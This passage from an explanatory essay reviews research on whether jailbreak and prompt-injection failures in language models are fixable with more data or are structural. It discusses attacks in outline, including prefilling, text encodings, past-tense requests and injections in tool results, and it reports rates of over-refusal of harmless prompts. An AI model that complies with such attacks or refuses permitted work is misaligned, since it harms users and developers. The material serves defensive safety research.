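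In *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?* (Gupta, Bhat and colleagues, 2021), a model that checked statements against tables often ignored the relevant rows, and fine-tuning on altered examples did not fix this. This is evidence against a simple shortage of examples, but it doesn't establish a structural flaw, because a different training method might still have worked.

### Fitting a floor

The second test is to train on growing amounts of data and estimate where the curve is heading. Suppose two chatbots have these failure rates:

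| Training examples | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 30% |
| 2,000 | 25% | 22.5% |
| 4,000 | 22.5% | 16.9% |

Chatbot A's failure rate is 20% + 20%·(500/n), where n is the amount of data, so each doubling of the data halves the part above the 20% floor. Chatbot B's failure rate is 40%·(500/n)^0.415, which has no floor and falls by a quarter with each doubling.

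With 400 independent test prompts, each measured rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the 2.5-point difference at 2,000 examples could easily be due to chance. At 4,000 examples the difference is 5.6 points, which is probably enough to tell these two curves apart.

In practice, the developer doesn't know the possible curves in advance and has to estimate the floor from noisy measurements. If the data double each time, three successive rates E₁, E₂ and E₃ give the floor

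F = (E₁·E₃ − E₂²)/(E₁ + E₃ − 2·E₂)

For measurements of 40%, 30% and 25%, the estimated floor F is 20%. If chance changes the third measurement to 23%, the estimate falls to 7%, and if chance changes it to 27%, the estimate rises to 26%. Three sizes are therefore almost useless for estimating a floor with a test set this small.

Even with the fourth size, the developer can't rule out every curve without a floor. One such curve falls by about 17% with each doubling of the data, passing through 38.2%, 31.5%, 26.1% and 21.5%, which are all within 2 points of Chatbot A's rates. This curve and the one with a floor would be about 6 points apart at 16,000 examples.

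Enlarging the test set may cost less than collecting that much training data. With 4,000 independent test prompts, the standard error falls to about 0.7 points, and the slowly falling curve would then fit Chatbot A's rates poorly. But more test prompts don't remove the variation between training runs, so a developer should train several models at each size.

The developer should also fit the curve to failures per attempt, since allowing many attempts per attack can hide an improvement. If the fitted curve has a floor, that floor applies only to the data mix and training method tested.

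### Varying the number and the kinds of attack separately

Even when the failure rate truly levels off above zero as data grows, the cause may be kinds of attack missing from the training data. To check, a developer can train one model on each of four sets: 1,000 examples from 5 kinds of attack, 1,000 from 20 kinds, 4,000 from the same 5 kinds, and 4,000 from the same 20. The developer then tests all four models on several kinds of attack that none of the sets contains.

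Coverage matters if both sets with 20 kinds do better, and the number of examples matters if both sets with 4,000 examples do better. The number of examples mattered more in the Egida experiments, while coverage apparently mattered more for adaptive prompt injections.

The developer has to hold out whole kinds of attack from training. A random split puts variants of the same attack in both the training and test sets, which makes the model look better at handling new attacks than it is. If the model fails on a held-out kind, the developer should next add a few dozen examples of it to the training data. If the model then improves greatly on that kind without refusing more of the matching harmless prompts, this indicates that the failure came from missing data.

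Safety training can cover some kinds of attack and miss others. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) tested Claude v1.3 with 32 harmful requests and a range of attacks. The model resisted every role-play attack, probably because Anthropic had trained it on harmful role play, but at least one other attack succeeded for each of the 32 requests.

Combinations of attacks need their own held-out test. Wei and colleagues found that combinations of simple techniques were the most effective attacks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests whether techniques that a model resists separately can succeed together. Thirty techniques make 435 possible pairs and 4,060 groups of three, so no developer can collect many examples of each. Training on some combinations and testing on others shows whether the model has learned anything that carries over to combinations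 it hasn't seen.

### Keeping the data and changing the method

If more examples and more kinds of attack don't help, the fourth test is to keep the data the same and change the training objective, the model or the interface.

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three models in three ways. In the simplest, the model imitated good answers to 16,000 harmless and 4,000 safety-related prompts. In the second, the safety answers also included reasoning about whether the request was harmful. The third used ORPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table shows failures on jailbreaks from WildJailbreak and refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

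| Training | Failures: Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B | Refusals: Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | 59.1% | 51.2% | 6.0% | 0.4% | 17.2% |
| Imitation | 47.8% | 44.2% | 35.3% | 59.6% | 36.0% | 62.4% |
| Imitation with reasoning | 45.3% | 38.6% | 36.6% | 42.8% | 0.8% | 24.0% |
| Preference pairs | 21.8% | 3.4% | 18.8% | 34.4% | 31.6% | 32.0% |

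Preference training reduced Gemma's failure rate to 3.4%, compared with about 44% for imitation, and produced slightly fewer false refusals. A developer who had tried only imitation might have concluded that Gemma couldn't do much better than 44%. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because preference training used 11,179 prompts instead of 20,000 and also showed the models bad answers. Imitation with reasoning and imitation without it are easier to compare. Adding reasoning hardly changed failures on WildJailbreak for Llama and Qwen, but it greatly reduced refusals of harmless prompts on all three models.

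Park and colleagues changed the method to address the past-tense failure. They identified the parts of each model that contributed to it, adjusted those parts temporarily during fine-tuning, and then removed the adjustment. Qwen's failure rate fell from 51% to 8%, and the model refused 70.5% of difficult harmless prompts, compared with 98.5% after the strongest ordinary fine-tuning. Gemma kept its general knowledge but still failed 19% of the time. The new method improved the trade-off on some models but did not eliminate it.

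### Rechecking the judge

A judge's false alarms can by themselves keep the measured failure rate from reaching zero, so the fifth test is to have people label a random sample of the remaining "failures" and a sample of the answers that passed. Labeling costs less than another training run, so it makes sense to do it both before and after the other tests.

Repeating the check matters because a new training method can change how answers look. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failure rate on past-tense requests with three judges and got 53%, 25% and 61%. They also noticed that OpenAI's o1 models often gave generic or less useful information in answers the judges counted as failures. If training makes answers less useful to an attacker but the judge counts any answer on the topic as a failure, the curve will look flat while the model improves.

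Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense examples greatly reduced its failure rate according to all three judges, although their exact rates differed. One judge's errors are therefore unlikely to explain the improvement.

### Competing objectives

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for jailbreaks that more data might not remove. One is that a model's objectives, such as following instructions and staying safe, can conflict. For example, GPT-4 answered 25% of 32 harmful requests when an added instruction restricted how it could word its answer, and none when the researchers reversed that instruction. They attribute this to the training objective, which rewards safety but also penalises moving too far from the original model.

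Some methods reduce failures without causing more false refusals, which suggests that this conflict does not impose a fixed trade-off between safety and usefulness. When Nguyen and colleagues added reasoning, Llama's failure rate on a second set of attacks fell from 34.3% to 6.7% and Gemma's from 31.0% to 7.9%, and both models also refused fewer harmless prompts. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly recommends measuring safety and usefulness together and not assuming that improving one must worsen the other.

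The conflict may still cause some failures under every method. A developer can look for this conflict by plotting failures against false refusals for several training objectives. If more data moves the model along the same curve but a new objective shifts the whole curve, the old objective was at least part of the problem.

### Mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues' other explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to handle many more kinds of input than safety training covers. When they put harmful requests into a simple text encoding, GPT-3.5 Turbo usually couldn't understand them and complied with 3%. GPT-4, which had learned to read the encoding without gaining the matching safety behaviour, complied with 34%.

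They conclude that more data and larger models don't guarantee that safety training will generalise as widely as a model's abilities, which is a weaker claim than that data can't help. Each failure to generalise is a gap in what the safety training covers, and the past-tense experiments show that a few hundred examples can close one. The problem would be structural if every new model gained abilities faster than developers could extend safety training to cover them.

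The best test is to compare failure rates over several generations of models on kinds of attack left out of their training. If the rate falls with each new model, safety training is generalising more widely. GPT-5.6's results on such attacks are encouraging, although many of the attacks still worked.

### Safety training that stops after a few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) found that safety training mainly changes the beginning of an answer. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96% of its answers to harmful requests with one of two stock phrases. Without safety training, the same model gave harmful answers to 69% of harmful requests. When the researchers forced its answers to start with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase.

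This suggests why training can stop early. The probability of a harmful answer to prompt x is

P(first token | x) · P(rest of the answer | x, first token)

Training can make a harmful answer very unlikely just by making the model unlikely to begin one. That no longer helps if an attacker can write the start of the answer for the model, which is called prefilling. The safety-trained model failed on 42% of requests when the attacker supplied the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, and on 57% with 40 tokens.

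More examples of ordinary refusals might not help, because they don't show a model how to recover after starting an answer badly. People have no reason to write answers that start badly and then recover, and a model that usually refuses rarely produces them during reinforcement learning. An experiment that added only ordinary refusals could therefore make it seem that more data can't lower the failure rate any further.

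Qi and colleagues supplied the missing kind of data by fine-tuning the model on 256 harmful requests, along with ordinary instructions. Half the time, the answer to a harmful request started with up to 100 tokens of harmful text before the refusal. The failure rate under prefilling fell to between 3% and 5%. On a general test of usefulness, the model's win rate against a reference model fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. By the inoculation test, the failure under prefilling came mostly from missing data.

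On one set of requests, the failure rate under suffixes found by search was still 19.0%, down from 65.6%. An attacker who could fine-tune the model on harmful data could also still undo its safety training. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites findings that as few as ten harmful examples can be enough, and argues for starting safety training during pretraining.

Later work disagrees about how deep the problem goes:

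- *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes it to the way models generate text. Each token has to fit the ones before it, so a model that has begun a harmful answer tends to continue it. This would also make a model vulnerable to attacks that don't target the beginning of the answer.
- *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that preference training in stages suppressed harmful text about three times as strongly as the standard method, including well after the opening tokens.
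- *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signs of recognising harm grow clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. They appear most clearly when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the model's turn.

The last two results suggest that models keep some ability to recognise harm throughout an answer, and that training or interface changes can make better use of that ability. *EvalSafetyGap* warns that this evidence comes from selected models and settings, and that it doesn't show that safety training changes only the style of answers.

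### Instructions and data in the same text

The remaining explanation is the one David C gave for prompt injection, that a language model has no fixed boundary between instructions and data.

Standard defence training may not teach a model to distinguish the developer's instructions from the user's. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-3.5 to resist instructions that override the developer's. The trained model refused 99.8% of overrides from the user, but also 99.2% of those from the developer, who has the authority to change the rules. Before this training, the rates were 100% and 74% respectively, so the training had made the model less sensitive to who was speaking.

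The same study trained Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 harmless examples that showed it how to treat user text as data. The model still failed on 67% of the attacks in each of the two hardest test sets. Adding examples with the developer's and user's text swapped reduced the failure rates to 4% and 28%. But when the researchers put harmless general instructions before the main one, the model often failed again, because it had learned to obey whatever came first. More examples reduced that problem too, but Wang and colleagues expect to keep finding new shortcuts as they fix each one this way.

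The researchers then changed the interface. Each token in a prompt has a position number, and they left a large gap in the numbering between the developer's text and the user's. With the original training data, this cut the failure rate on one of the two hard sets from 67% to 38% for Llama and from 30% to 8% for Gemma. On the other set, the rate fell much less, from 67% to 63% for Llama and from 63% to 50% for Gemma. Since the training examples were the same, the lack of a clear boundary must have caused some of the failures.

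In *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON*, an October 2026 IBM project, Shbita, Hind and colleagues mark the boundary between instructions and data by putting every instruction and piece of data in a labelled block. A separate block names the instruction to carry out and the data to use. The labels use reserved tokens that ordinary text can't produce, so an attacker can't forge them inside a document. They trained 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models on 4.6 billion tokens in this format, including prompts with extra instructions that the model should ignore.

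| Attack | 3B: ordinary format | 3B: marked | 8B: ordinary format | 8B: marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injections in text | 100% | 0.1% | 96.3% | 0.02% |
| Injections in tool results | 99.2% | 5.6% | 52.8% | 3.1% |
| Security team's attacks hidden in data | 97.2% | 15.4% | 99.3% | 20.2% |
| Security team's direct attacks by the user | 82.4% | 62.9% | 90.8% | 67.3% |
| Security team's attacks over several turns | 85.0% | 72.0% | 85.0% | 63.0% |

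The marked format helped most when the attack was in the data, as we would expect if the flaw were structural. When the user is the attacker, the harmful instruction is in the place reserved for real instructions, so the boundary offers little protection. Average performance on general tasks was unchanged for the smaller model and 1.4 points lower for the larger one.

This is strong evidence that changing the interface and training together can remove most injection failures on known benchmarks. It doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the training data also included 130,000 examples of injections. A cleaner experiment would train both formats on the same injections. The model also has to learn to respect the labels, because no separate mechanism enforces them. The security team's more varied attacks still succeeded 15% to 20% of the time, which supports David C's advice to limit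 the damage an injection can do.

### A flaw that depends on the method

In several of these cases, a failure that seemed built in under one training method became much rarer under another. Calling a flaw structural therefore makes sense only if we specify what stays fixed, such as the training method or the input format. For example, a model that can't separate instructions from data in the usual chat format may do so fairly well when the input is divided into marked blocks.

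One successful fix shows that a model can overcome a failure, but ten failed attempts may only mean that nobody has tried the right data or method. Even the theorem of Wolf and colleagues assumes, rather than proves, that some harmful behaviour survives training. For a developer with a limited budget, though, a flaw that no affordable method can fix has the same practical consequences as one that nobody can fix.

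The table suggests what to do when a curve has a particular shape.

| Pattern | Likely causes | Next test | Sensible spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures keep falling steadily with each doubling of the data | Too few examples | Train on a larger set and track false refusals | More data from the same mix |
| Failures level off on every kind of attack | Judge errors, a large attack budget, slow improvement or a structural flaw | Have people label the remaining failures, and measure single attempts | Human labels and more independent test prompts |
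| Failures fall on familiar kinds but stay flat on held-out kinds | Missing coverage or a learned shortcut | Add a few examples of one held-out kind | People or programs that find new kinds of attack |
| Failures fall while refusals of harmless look-alikes rise | General caution, a shortcut or competing objectives | Test matched harmless prompts and plot both rates | Harmless look-alikes, then a different objective |
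| Failures stay high after training on that exact kind | A flaw in the model, objective or interface, or ineffective training | Use the same data with another method, model or interface | Engineering work and limits on what an attack can damage |
| Failures rise as the data grow | Too many examples of a few kinds, forgetting or chance | Repeat the run and give each kind equal weight | Rebalancing the existing data |
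| Results vary widely between similar runs | Chance in training or a small test set | Train several models at each size | Repeated runs before any new training data |
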